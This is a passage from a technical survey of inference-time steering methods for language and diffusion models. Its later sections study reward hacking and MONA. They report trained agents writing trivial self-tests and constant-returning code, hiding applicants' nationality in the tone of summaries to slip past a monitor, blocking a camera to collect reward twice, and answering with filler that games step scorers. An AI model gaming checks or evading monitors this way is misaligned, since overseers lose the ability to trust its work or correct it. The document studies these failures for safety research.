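$$\pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(\text{token} \mid \text{prefix})\; e^{\lambda V(\text{prefix} + \text{token})}$$

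The formula has the same form as in reward-guided decoding, except that a forecast of the final reward replaces the reward model's unreliable score for a fragment. Suppose the base model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and they lead to prefixes with values of 0.3 and 0.8. At $\lambda = 4$ the weights are $0.9e^{1.2} = 2.99$ and $0.1e^{3.2} = 2.45$, so the rarer token's share rises from 10% to 45%. At $\lambda = 10$ it reaches 94%. Mudgal and colleagues prove that the rule gives the best trade-off between the advantage of the next token and the KL divergence, which measures how far the token probabilities have moved from the base model's.

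The scorer can be trained in two ways. CD-FUDGE samples complete answers from the base model and trains the scorer to predict an answer's reward from each of its prefixes. Each target is a single Monte Carlo return, but the squared-error loss pushes the prediction towards the average return over similar prefixes. CD-Q bootstraps by setting the target for a prefix to the average of the scorer's own values for all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It uses the true reward only at the end of the text.

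The decoder can also score longer blocks. It samples $K$ continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest value, and repeats from there. When the reward was answer length, sampling six continuations per block did about as well as choosing the best of 50 complete answers, with a similar KL divergence. This worked with CD-Q but not with CD-FUDGE, whose predictions were much noisier.

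The results were weaker when the reward was a model's score for helpfulness and harmlessness. Steering token by token helped little. Steering by blocks helped substantially, but choosing the best of many complete answers still worked better. Inaccurate scorers were part of the problem. Even on complete answers, they matched people's preferences in only 63% of test pairs, compared with 71% for the reward model that supplied their training targets.

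Controlled decoding looks only one token or block ahead, so the scorer has to predict how the rest of the generation will turn out. The scorer in these experiments was as large as the base model, so steering every token roughly doubles the computation. When each candidate must be scored separately, *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the most probable tokens, as reward-guided decoding does.

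Learned scorers can also fail outright. In a case study in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), a scorer trained on ten Llama3-8B-Instruct answers to each of 10,000 prompts gave almost no useful information about the final reward. Changing the learning rate and the architecture did not help, although one of the architectures had worked on answers from another model.

Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, search further before relying on a predicted reward. They add a channel to the language model that, after every token, predicts the final reward. The decoder generates several short continuations, by default ten tokens each, branches again from each, and keeps the initial continuation that leads to the highest predicted reward. This beat always taking the most probable token in 79.7% of comparisons. With four branches at each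 of three levels, the decoder looks 30 tokens ahead and, by their calculation, produces text about three times more slowly if the hardware generates all the branches of a level at once. Total computation grows far more, since the last level alone has 64 branches.

### The soft value

Steering usually has two aims, a high reward and outputs that the base model could plausibly have produced. Like many researchers who steer diffusion models, Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, combine them in one target distribution:

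$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x)\, e^{\lambda R(x)}$$

Raising an output's reward by 1 makes it $e^\lambda$ times as likely, relative to the base model. The sampler builds $x$ in steps, so it has to give each possible next state the total weight of all the outputs that lie beyond it. That total is the next state's base probability multiplied by the average of $e^{\lambda R}$ over the base model's completions. The soft value is the logarithm of this average, divided by $\lambda$ to return it to the scale of the reward:

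$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\lambda R} \mid s\big]$$

This is the formula that Kang and colleagues use in training, with $\lambda = 1/\alpha$. The correct probability of each step is then

$$\pi^*(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = p_{\text{base}}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t)\; \frac{e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1})}}{e^{\lambda V_{\text{soft}}(s_t)}}$$

Multiplying these probabilities over a whole run cancels the intermediate soft values, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves the base probability of the run times $e^{\lambda R}$ and a constant, as the target requires.

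The plain average does not have this property, as the two openings in Rashid and colleagues' counterexample show. Suppose the base model picks each opening half the time and $\lambda = 1$.

| Opening | Plain average | Soft value | Share if steered by the plain average | Share in the target distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or −6 | 0 | 5.3 | 1.8% | 78.7% |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 98.2% | 21.3% |

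The plain average is right only if the base model finishes the text. A sampler that keeps steering will nearly always choose the ending worth 6 after the first opening. Controlled decoding has this mismatch because its rule is optimal for choosing one token before the base model writes the rest, but the decoder applies the rule at every token. Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their token-level objective is more restrictive than one for the whole text.

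For small $\lambda$ the soft value is approximately $\mathbb{E}[R] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\operatorname{Var}(R)$, so the plain average is inaccurate when the rewards vary widely or the steering is strong. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues that using the plain average, or the reward of a one-jump prediction, leaves an error that never shrinks. It instead trains a predictor on $e^R$ and takes the logarithm of the prediction. Every method has to estimate the soft value in practice, and *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) points out that these estimates need not be consistent from one step to the next, in which case the cancellation above is no longer exact.

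### Particle resampling

A common way to sample from the target without training a value network is sequential Monte Carlo, or particle resampling, the same procedure that Luo and colleagues apply to masked diffusion language models. For images it runs as follows:

1. Start several pictures, called particles, from different noise.
2. Let the base model denoise each of them for a few steps.
3. Give each particle a weight of $e^{\lambda g}$, where $g$ is its stepwise gain, the change in the reward of the one-jump prediction.
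4. Draw a new set of particles in proportion to the weights, so that promising pictures multiply and poor ones disappear, and repeat from step 2.

If the first weight uses the starting score itself, the weights multiply to $e^{\lambda R}$ over the whole run. With infinitely many particles and exact values, the procedure samples from the target distribution. It requires one run of the base model per particle, plus scoring, and relies on one-jump predictions for everything after the current step.

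Real runs use few particles, so one image can take nearly all the weight. After a few rounds of resampling, the surviving particles are then copies of it that differ only in late details. *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2026) shows four particles for one prompt that ended as almost the same image. The early rounds do the most harm because they decide which layouts survive when the predictions are least accurate.

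### Diffusion Tree Sampling

Jain and colleagues adapt Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, to denoising. Each node in the tree is a partly denoised image and stores an estimate of its soft value and a count of visits. The root is artificial, and its children are different draws of starting noise. Each pass through the tree has four stages.

1. *Selection.* Start at the root and move to a child with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat V}$. Repeat until reaching a finished picture or a node that may still have more children. The base probabilities don't appear in this rule because the base model has already drawn the children.
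2. *Expansion.* Take one new denoising step from that node, with fresh noise, and add the result to the tree.
3. *Rollout.* Let the base model finish the picture, and add the states along the way to the tree, which ordinary tree search does not do.
4. *Backup.* Score the finished picture, then work back to the root, setting the soft value of each node from the soft values of its children.

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and a node has two finished pictures below it, with rewards 1 and 3. Its soft value is $\log\tfrac{1}{2}(e^1 + e^3) = 2.43$. If its sibling has a soft value of 2.2, the first node has a 56% chance of selection and the sibling 44%. A later pass finishes a third picture below the first node, with reward 0. This lowers the node's estimate to 2.07, making the sibling slightly more likely to be selected. Later results can therefore correct earlier choices, whereas a particle method can't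 bring back a picture it dropped. The printed pseudocode sums the children's exponentiated values, but the derivation averages them. If the code also sums them, it would overestimate the values of nodes with many children.

The number of children a node may have grows with its visits. For images, the limit is $2N^{0.8}$ after $N$ visits, so by this formula the first 36 or so passes all start from fresh noise, and the tree begins to reuse earlier paths only after that. The tree branches at only five points in a run of 50 denoising steps, so a pass takes between 10 and 50 network evaluations, depending on where it leaves the existing tree.

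Jain and colleagues prove that the distribution of outputs converges to the target distribution as the number of passes goes to infinity. DTS*, their variant for finding one excellent output, always moves to the child with the highest sum of its value and a bonus for having few visits.

They also measured the accuracy of the value estimates, using diffusion models that generate points in a plane. They took the true soft value of a noisy state to be the logarithm of the average exponentiated reward over 1,000 rollouts of the base model. They then compared three estimates with it: the reward of the one-jump prediction, the reward of a single completion from a noise-free sampler, and the value in the tree. The first two had high bias and high variance, which generally grew with the noise, and at the noisiest steps the one-jump predictions were close to random. The tree's estimates had lower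 bias and variance because they use real final rewards and combine many rollouts.

A single completion is biased even when its reward is typical for the state, because the typical reward is below the soft value. The one-jump prediction gives the same answer every time, so its variance presumably reflects how much the error changes from state to state. The measurement may not carry over to images, because a plane is much easier to search. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a model that generates DNA sequences. Raising the number of Monte Carlo samples from 5 to 50 steadily reduced the error, while the score of the clean prediction stayed biased even in the last steps.

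Jain and colleagues steered a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, to produce one class at a time. The reward was a classifier's log-probability for that class. FID measures the distance between generated and real pictures, and lower is better.

| Method, one million network evaluations | FID | Average reward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle resampling | 0.313 | −0.102 | 0.487 |
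| DAS (particles plus reward gradients) | 0.241 | −0.584 | 0.530 |
| Diffusion Tree Sampling | 0.195 | −0.305 | 0.542 |

Particle resampling got the highest reward of the three methods and produced the images furthest from the real ones, because it concentrated on a few that the classifier scored highly. The advantage over DAS is less certain, since the FID scores in that comparison each varied by about 0.04 between classes.

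For text-to-image generation with Stable Diffusion v1.5, DTS* matched generating many pictures and keeping the best one, with up to five times less computation. In the class-conditional tests, tree sampling matched the best competitor's FID with up to ten times less computation. The abstract of *Diffusion Tree Sampling* in the ML Anthology index puts these savings at two and five times, respectively. Jain and colleagues repeat the larger figures in the conference paper, but the smaller ones are safer to rely on.

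The particle method scored higher than DTS* in one comparison, at every budget, with a predictor of aesthetic quality as the reward and animal names as prompts. However, its pictures were visibly over-optimised on all the prompts, while those from DTS* still showed the animal. The aesthetic predictor does not measure whether a picture fits its prompt.

Jain and colleagues suggest that soft values protect against this. A state's soft value depends on how probable its high-reward endings are under the base model, so an improbable image with a very high reward adds little. This may be only part of the explanation. The particle method ran with $\lambda = 10$ in this test, while the paper's default is 1. On text, DTS* worked best with $\lambda$ at infinity, where the soft value becomes the best reward found. That setting removes the protection, yet the outputs stayed varied.

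The tree is most useful for generating many outputs from one prompt, because drawing from a finished tree needs no further network evaluations. The draws start to repeat after a certain number. Because the passes depend on each other, they are harder to run in parallel than particles. For a reward that stays fixed, Jain and colleagues propose adding a learned value network. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) develops such a model as an alternative to biased one-jump predictions and rollouts that take a lot of compute.

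### One set of lookahead samples for every state

Finishing 50 pictures from each state of a 100-step run would take about 250,000 denoising steps. Kim and colleagues' method, LiDAR, instead generates 50 pictures once per prompt, from scratch, with a quick sampler that takes about five steps per picture, or about 250 in total. A reward model scores the pictures, and the main run uses the scores at every step.

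The method works because the noise follows a known formula. If a noisy image $s$ consists of a clean picture plus Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, then the closer a lookahead picture $x_i$ lies to $s$, the more likely it is to be the picture under the noise. This gives each picture a weight, and the weights give the soft value:

$$w_i(s) \propto e^{-\|s - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(s)\, e^{\lambda r_i}$$

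The weights here add up to 1, and $r_i$ is the reward of picture $i$. No network appears between $s$ and the estimate, so the gradient has a simple formula too:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{soft}}(s) \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(w_i^r - w_i\big)\, \frac{x_i}{\sigma^2}$$

where $w_i^r$ is the weight after multiplying by $e^{\lambda r_i}$ and rescaling. If two pictures are equally close to $s$ and the reward makes one of them three times as heavy, its weight rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The sampler then moves towards it and away from the other.

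Kim and colleagues used ImageReward as the reward and GenEval as an independent test. The times below are for four pictures from the model SDXL.

| Method | GenEval | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, 100 steps | 0.545 | 42 |
| Unsteered, 250 steps | 0.559 | 104 |
| DATE (gradient through the reward model) | 0.570 | 272 |
| LiDAR, 50 lookahead pictures of 8 steps | 0.585 | 98 |
| LiDAR, 100 lookahead pictures of 1 step | 0.598 | 79 |

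LiDAR reached DATE's best GenEval score about 9.5 times faster than DATE did. On the smaller Stable Diffusion v1.5, using three rough lookahead images, each generated in three steps, raised the GenEval score from 0.426 to 0.439 and added less than half a second.

LiDAR bases its guidance on finished pictures that were not generated from the current state. With so few samples, the set may contain nothing like the picture the run is heading toward. Late in denoising, the current image lies much closer to one lookahead picture than to the others, so both sets of weights settle on that picture and the guidance fades. The method therefore probably mainly affects the layout. Kim and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 5,000, which reduced diversity slightly. At that strength, the early guidance probably steers almost entirely toward the best-scoring picture in the set.

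### Each denoising step as a separate problem

The next noisy image depends on the random noise that the sampler adds, so one can steer by choosing that noise. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) treats every denoising step as its own bandit problem, in which each choice of noise has an immediate payoff, the reward of the one-jump prediction. This ignores how the choice changes the options at later steps.

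Ramesh and Mardani's search starts each step from a random noise vector and improves it over 20 rounds. In each round it tries four candidates, keeps the one whose predicted picture scores best, and looks near that one in the next round. With probability 0.4, a candidate is a fresh random draw instead of a neighbour. They compared this with a tree search that finishes each picture before scoring it but can choose only among four fixed noise vectors at each step. The comparison used small ImageNet pictures made in 18 steps.

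| Method | Network evaluations | Classifier's probability for the right class | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18 | 0.378 | 0.497 |
| Best of 4 pictures | 72 | 0.546 | 0.577 |
| Step-by-step search, neighbours only | 1,440 | 0.626 | 0.608 |
| Tree search | 3,888 | 0.967 | 0.758 |
| Step-by-step search with fresh draws | 1,440 | 0.989 | 0.981 |

The step-by-step search outperformed the tree search, which looks further ahead, with about a third of the compute. The tree search's compute also grows with the square of the number of denoising steps, while the step-by-step search's grows linearly.

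The two searches also differ in how much choice they have, so the comparison does not show that looking ahead is useless. The step-by-step search examines 80 noise vectors at every step, and by moving between neighbouring vectors it can reach noise that the sampler would almost never draw. A brightness of 0.981 on a scale that ends at 1 means the picture is nearly white, so the search achieved a high reward by making the image worse. Ramesh and Mardani list over-optimisation among the limitations.

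They also found that the predicted score responds most to changes at the middle steps, whereas He and colleagues found that the first steps mattered most. The two studies measured different things. A one-jump prediction from nearly pure noise is blurry and changes little with the noise, even if the finished picture would change a lot.

### Guidance strength in a driving model

A search over noise vectors has an enormous number of options. If the steering comes down to one number per step, it becomes possible to try every option and measure the result. Seo and Joa (2026), in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*, published in October, do this for Alpamayo 1.5, a model that writes out its reasoning about a traffic scene and then generates a driving path in a few denoising steps. The reasoning is sometimes wrong, and following it fully can take the car off its route. They therefore control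 how strongly it acts at each step:

$$\text{velocity} = v_{\text{without}} + w\,(v_{\text{with}} - v_{\text{without}})$$

Here $v_{\text{with}}$ and $v_{\text{without}}$ are the network's proposed directions with and without the reasoning. Setting $w = 1$ gives the original model, $w = 0$ removes the reasoning, and $w > 1$ amplifies it.

Seo and Joa find the action value of a weight by applying it for one step from a saved state, letting the current controller finish the path, and comparing the path with a recorded drive. The starting noise is fixed and the sampler adds none, so one completion gives the exact value and the variance formula for sampled rollouts does not apply. They try every weight at every state they visit, train small critics to predict the differences, and add a penalty for moving away from a reference weight. They then repeat the measurements with the improved controller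 finishing the paths.

These measurements use rollouts to the end of the path, but they are made before deployment. Once deployed, the controller runs no rollouts and uses only the critics. The remaining extra work is computing both velocities at every step. If the controller chose among seven weights over ten steps, measuring all of them along one path would take $7 \times (10 + 9 + \dots + 1) = 385$ denoising steps, which is a small number because the path is short.

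In a simulator built from real drives, the controller reduced the error of the planned paths by 16.5% compared with the original model. The best single weight reduced it by 10.3%, and a GRPO-style method by 13.8%. The first round of measurement alone reduced it by 15.0%, so improving the controller that finishes the paths added little. When the model drove the car in the simulator, it passed 262 of 300 scenes with the controller and 252 without it. Seo and Joa ran each scene once, so the ten-scene gap is modest evidence of improvement.

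On the hidden test of Waymo's driving benchmark, the system scored 8.135, ahead of the best published result of 8.079. The paper does not report Alpamayo's score without steering on that test, so the lead may come more from Alpamayo than from the steering. On 358 other Waymo scenes, the controller raised Alpamayo's score from 8.236 to 8.303.

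## When the reward is flawed: long horizons and reward hacking

The methods so far take the reward as given and try to estimate the return well. Rewards are often wrong in places, though, and strong optimisation finds those places, as when particle resampling over-optimised its animal pictures for an aesthetic score. A long horizon adds to the problem because it also credits the steps that prepared the mistake. Write each reward as the score the designer would have wanted plus an error, $r_k = r_k^* + e_k$. The expected return of step $t$ then contains

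$$\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, \mathbb{E}[e_k \mid s_t, a_t]$$

If the reward error is the same whatever the model does at step $t$, the baseline removes it. If the choice at step $t$ can increase a later error, that increase raises the step's return. At $\gamma = 0$, only the error in the step's own reward remains.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two forms. A single-step hack is one bad action that scores well, such as a chatbot telling users what they like to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the high return only together. An overseer who checks one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

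### A two-step exploit

Suppose a model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code to pass them. There are no trusted tests, so the code's score is the share of the model's own tests that it passes. An overseer also scores the tests, mainly for correctness. The numbers in this example are invented.

| First step | Overseer's score for the tests | Code's score on those tests | Return at γ = 1 | Share of trusted tests passed |
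|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| One easy test, ten times | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

The easy test is correct, and the code passes it. If the model picks each option half the time, the average return is 1.65, so ordinary training credits the easy test with +0.15 and the varied tests with −0.15, which makes the exploit more likely.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what the first step gets credit for:

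$$\text{ordinary: } \max_{a_t}\; r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_{a_t}\; r_t + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

The approval $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. In the example, it is the overseer's score for the tests. The average score is 0.85, so the varied tests get +0.05 and the easy test −0.05. The code still gets a reward at the second step, but that reward is no longer credited to the tests.

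MONA is therefore the greedy rule, $\gamma = 0$, with foresight added through the reward. The result depends on how good the forecast in the approval is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because choosing the step with the highest value under the expert's policy is one round of policy improvement.

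They also prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by making its current step look better to the overseer than it is.

### Tests and loan decisions

Farquhar and colleagues built two environments for language models, each with two steps, and trained Gemini 1.5 Flash in both. Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second reward counted towards the first step.

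The first environment is the programming task, with 649 training problems and 500 for evaluation. The model writes ten tests and then the code. A second copy of Gemini scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, and this score counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. Under ordinary training, a gain of more than 0.1 on the code therefore outweighs any loss of test quality. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the prompt told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

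After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. Later its code just returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote a real sorting function. Across ten random seeds, the ordinary agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents but did worse on trusted tests that neither saw. Both kinds of agent tried the exploit during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

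In the second environment, the model summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any hint of the applicant's nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicts the right answer every time and cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. The reward is 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the highest possible average reward without using nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

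The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly, and the monitor rarely flagged either. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

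The penalty did not cause the hiding. In one run the team accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the agent still encoded nationality in the tone. *Do models say what they learn?* supports this with a separate experiment, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on similar loan data without a monitor. The model followed the nationality rule in about 99.5% of held-out cases and never gave nationality as a reason.

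### Varying the horizon: Camera Dropbox

Two steps are too few to study the effect of horizon length, so the third environment is a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a 4×4 grid is meant to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 per move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box fall in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice.

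The approval comes from a policy that Farquhar and colleagues trained to push in a single box. They took its value function and, in some runs, added random noise to imitate a poor forecaster. They then let the agent optimise over a window of $M$ steps:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k} + r^A\Big]$$

The general version has the same form as bootstrapping after $M$ rewards, with the overseer's forecast in place of the critic's. In the grid world, the approval was instead added to the reward at every step of the window. $M = 1$ is MONA and $M = 50$ is ordinary training.

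With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended at $M = 1$. As the window grew, it began to block the camera, first from starting positions where the exploit took few moves and eventually from nearly all of them. With noisy approval, the agent could not do the task at very short windows, but there was still a range of longer windows in which it did the task without cheating. Lindner, one of the paper's authors, put that range at something like 5 to 15 steps in an interview with Filan (2025), *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. With no approval at all, the agent needed a longer window to solve the task, but it cheated less than with very noisy approval.

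The safe range also depends on how hard the exploit is. In a variant where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, the safe window was longer when blocking it took more boxes.

Farquhar and colleagues also started training from a policy that always cheated. Training with MONA removed the cheating in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch, so MONA changes what training reinforces and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

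Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, re-analysed the data released from the neural-network version. The ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and did the task properly in 7.7%, while the MONA agent blocked it in 0% and did the task properly in 99.9%. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they come from the original runs rather than new training.

### Rollouts as approval

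The most important result for Monte Carlo methods is that one variant failed. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues took the forecast from a rollout in which a frozen copy of the model read the summary and made the decision. They used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary.

The exploit came back. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy, and nationality again determined the decisions. The optimisation was still myopic, but the approval depended on the outcome, so the credit did too.

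VinePPO's value estimates also depend on outcomes, and so does a stepwise gain whose score comes from finished outputs, even at $\gamma = 0$. Such methods remove noise from the credit or shorten the window over which they sum it, but they don't correct errors in the reward. An overseer's forecast leaves out an exploit only if the forecast doesn't depend on the outcomes that the exploit corrupts.

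Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank the ways of making the forecast by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is to judge whether the step would help the overseer finish the task themselves. The next safest is the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be to the agent, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice most often. A prediction market or a team of researchers could foresee more, but the participants might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that it comes from an exploit. Simulated outcomes are riskier still, and observing the real outcome turns MONA back into ordinary training.

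### What MONA gives up, and the objections

A forecast made without seeing outcomes can also miss good plans. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first thought it was a mistake, but it turned out to be excellent. An overseer would probably not have approved it beforehand, so MONA would have had trouble learning it. Greedy choice usually misses good plans in this way, and MONA reduces the problem only as far as the overseer can recognise good steps.

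Filan thinks the Move 37 example may be too pessimistic. Commentators did not dismiss the move once they had seen it, and judging a move is easier than inventing one. He suggested training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass its overseer. Lindner agreed that such an agent might become significantly superhuman without finding every exceptional move.

MONA also does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, some agents wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, which a penalty on long code limited. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a post accompanying the paper, argue that trading multi-step hacks for single-step ones is still progress, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead an evaluator. They don't guarantee that MONA prevents serious exploits, since each step toward one might happen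 to look best. For the systems of early 2025, the paper recommended monitoring for hacks and fixing them as they appeared, and it reserved MONA for much more capable systems.

Filan's sharpest objection is that the easy tests are correct, so a grader that checks only correctness should score them as highly as varied ones, and MONA would then have no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the grader, though told to judge correctness, probably also gave broader tests higher scores. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's protection in this environment may therefore depend on the grader scoring broader tests slightly higher. In the worked example, that protection disappears if both kinds of test score 0.9.

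Another objection goes back to a 2020 essay by the researcher Richard Ngo. An overseer who judges a step by imagining its consequences can be misled about them, and will then approve the first step of a bad plan. Filan and Lindner worked out that this can happen when the overseer foresees the high reward but not how the agent will get it. An overseer who sees no benefit in the first step won't reward it, and one who foresees the whole plan will reject it. Lindner considered such partial foresight unlikely for a person thinking a plan through, and more plausible for a prediction market.

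The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour, and real overseers have no such policy. Heath replaced it with two small classifiers that predict, for each step, the probability of intended behaviour and the probability of cheating, and used the first minus the second as the approval. The best run never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single seed. The setup also needs labelled examples of cheating, whereas MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise a hack.

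No one in these exchanges disputes that the environments are artificial. Lindner named realistic tests as the most important missing work.

### Adding up step scores

A flawed reward causes a different problem when every step has a score. A process reward model is a network that scores individual reasoning steps, which seems to give a denser signal than a single reward at the end. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that the obvious way to use these scores, treating them as immediate rewards and adding them up, made training collapse.

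They show why with a nine-step answer to a problem about rotating a complex number. The first three steps plan the solution. The next six carry it out, and several of them are wrong. The table gives each step's score and three versions of its credit, before any baseline is subtracted.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores to the end | Lowest-score rule | Smoothed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plan) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.14 |
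| 2 (plan) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.19 |
| 3 (plan) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.27 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.21 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.25 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.05 |

Adding up the step rewards favours planning and penalises the attempt to solve the problem. An answer that stopped after the plan would total 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole answer. Models trained this way learned to plan without solving anything. Harmless filler also raises the total by adding steps.

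Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum, and call the method PURE. If $w$ is the step with the lowest score, then

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_T) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

An answer is then only as good as its worst step, and extra steps cannot raise its score. The steps up to the worst one share the blame, while later ones get none. In practice, they multiply each score by a weight that is larger for lower scores and then add up the results, so existing training code needs no other change:

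$$r_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\tau}}\; r_i$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the exact rule. The smoothed column uses $\tau = 1$, and the experiments used 0.1.

They trained the scorer on PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked reasoning steps as right or wrong, and then trained three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average over five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. The model improved when trained with the minimum score instead. The averages below are for the best checkpoint of each run.

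| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer check only | Step scores, plus answers for 10% of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

Runs with step scores needed about 30% as many training steps as runs with the answer check alone to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. The gain from adding a few known answers is less certain for the middle model because nearly all of it comes from AMC23, a set of about 40 competition problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. Without that set, the two averages are 45.4 and 46.0.

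Using the minimum step score delays reward hacking but does not prevent it. When step scores were the only signal, the true success rate fell sharply at about training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The models had learned to answer with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing. The scorer processes text from left to right, without information about whether a solution will follow, so it does not penalize these answers. The minimum also gives no reward for finishing. The three planning steps in the table have a minimum of 0.75, the same as any complete solution whose weakest step scores 0.75. Rewards based on known answers do favor finishing, which is probably why they helped to keep training stable.

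Answer checks can be flawed too. In a run with doubled step rewards, the checker began to accept long, repetitive answers as correct at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365.

### Choosing a horizon

The horizon has to be long enough to credit good plans, but a longer horizon also credits longer exploits. Discounting is a weak safeguard because, at $\gamma = 0.95$, a step that prepares an exploit still receives 46% of a reward that arrives 15 steps later. It also reduces the credit for good plans just as much. A fixed window passes back no reward from beyond its end, although a preparatory step can still get credit if it happens to score well within the window.

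A medium-length window can also do worse than a very short or very long one. Farquhar and colleagues describe a choice between two paths, one with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. Adding up the rewards over one step or all three favors the first path, but adding them up over two steps favors the second, which has the lower total.

| Steps counted | First path | Second path | Choice |
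|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | First |

The one-step rule is right in this case by luck, and counting two steps loses 182 points. So lengthening the window until results stop improving is not safe, even if the reward is correct.

When the reward may be wrong, the observed return can't settle the choice either, since in the programming and loan tasks it was higher for the agents that cheated. Trusted tests kept out of training can reveal the cheating where they exist. Otherwise, the limit has to come from the overseer. Lindner advises using the longest step within which the model can't do serious harm or set up something irreversible, and measuring how well the overseer judges steps of that length. In Camera Dropbox, the safe window grew with the number of moves the exploit needed, but that number is unknown for an exploit nobody has discovered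 yet.
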